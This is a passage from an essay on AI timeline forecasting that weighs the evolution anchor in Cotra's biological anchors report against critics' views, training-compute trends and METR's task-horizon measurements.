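Jennifer Lin shared Yudkowsky's doubts about the algorithms of 2020 but drew almost the opposite conclusion. She expected transformative AI to come from a paradigm more efficient than deep learning, and could imagine the breakthroughs taking well over 30 years. If she is right, somebody could be able to afford the computation by 2067 or 2080 without anyone knowing how to use it.

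Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answers this kind of objection in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He argues that Cotra's forecast is too early only if a missing breakthrough stays out of reach for decades, even as moderate successes attract more money and talent to the field. That is a good answer for forecasts that run to the middle of the century or later. But Karnofsky concedes that, besides computation, researchers need a way to let an AI practise important tasks an enormous number of times, which may be prohibitively difficult.

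Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10 to 3 percent, citing the efficiency of gradient descent, but this changes Cotra's combined forecast only slightly. According to Epoch AI, that forecast gave a 47 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050. Even if the evolution anchor contributed nothing to that figure, the other five anchors, with 80 percent of the weight, would give an average chance of 59 percent. Moving seven points of weight to them would therefore raise the forecast by about four percentage points.

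The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model amounts to assuming that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, people will eventually be able to afford any computation, even simulating 500 million years of evolution. Alexander thinks this matters little for the forecast as a whole, because AI seems on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. But the complaint is fair for the evolution anchor, whose date depends almost entirely on how far hardware can improve.

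### The forecast after six years

Published estimates put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although companies rarely disclose the figures. That is close to the 4 × 10^26 that Cotra's assumptions imply for 2025. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* forecast only about 8 × 10^25 for that year, with an upper estimate of 1.4 × 10^26.

Such a run uses over 14 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor. By Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes perform as many operations in 50 seconds. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, the run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor and about an eightieth of the median for short horizons, but still 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

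Yet the resulting systems can do far more than any worm. METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, tests models on software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. Its "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. The result strengthens Cotra's argument from AlphaStar. Training can produce at least some human abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used.

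By 2022 Cotra had also brought her central estimate forward, from about 2050 in the original report to 2040. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. Its median estimate was 2043. In 2025 John Crox recalculated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer figures for computing and algorithms and got 2030.

The evolution anchor had little to do with the error in Cotra's forecast. Alexander points out that her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the anchor for a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days barely changes the result. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure.) He thinks Cotra has so far been right that no new paradigm would replace deep learning, and that Yudkowsky was probably right to expect AI well before the 2050s.

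The failure of larger training runs to produce transformative AI slightly favours the anchors that require more computation. Cotra reasoned that if AlphaStar's computation, or a little more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. She therefore ruled out the smallest amounts, which removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10 percent of the short-horizon one, but barely changed the others. Companies have since used thousands of times as much computation as AlphaStar without achieving the transformation she had in mind. Repeating her adjustment would remove more from the anchors that require the least computation and shift some weight to the rest, including evolution. However, the rapid growth in abilities is stronger evidence in favour of the anchors that require less computation.

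### A limit for AI, but not for evolution

Suppose a company trains a human-level AI with 10^30 FLOP. Cotra's upper bound of 10^41 FLOP would hold by eleven orders of magnitude, because engineers would have needed much less computation than evolution used. But this would not show that 10^41 FLOP is enough to rerun evolution, because the company would have used gradient descent and a vast amount of text written by people. Neither would be available to a population starting from simulated worms.

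A participant in the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* was uneasy about people treating the anchor as an upper bound, since it leaves out the environment. That omission matters little for a forecast of AI in general. Karnofsky calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" for that purpose. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends Cotra's method as a way to set limits on the date.

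For a literal rerun of evolution, the omission can move the date by centuries. If the environment or a correction for luck raised the total to 10^47 FLOP, and better algorithms again cut that by five orders of magnitude, the search would need 10^42 FLOP, a million times what would be affordable in 2080 under Cotra's assumptions. If hardware had reached its limit and budgets grew by 3 percent a year, the search would become affordable in about 2550.

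Ordinary training might also stall before reaching human level, perhaps because it needs a breakthrough of the kind Lin described. Forecasters would then have reason to give the evolution anchor more weight. But evolution would be no cheaper than before, and on the updated figures researchers could not afford even the anchor's median until the late 2060s.
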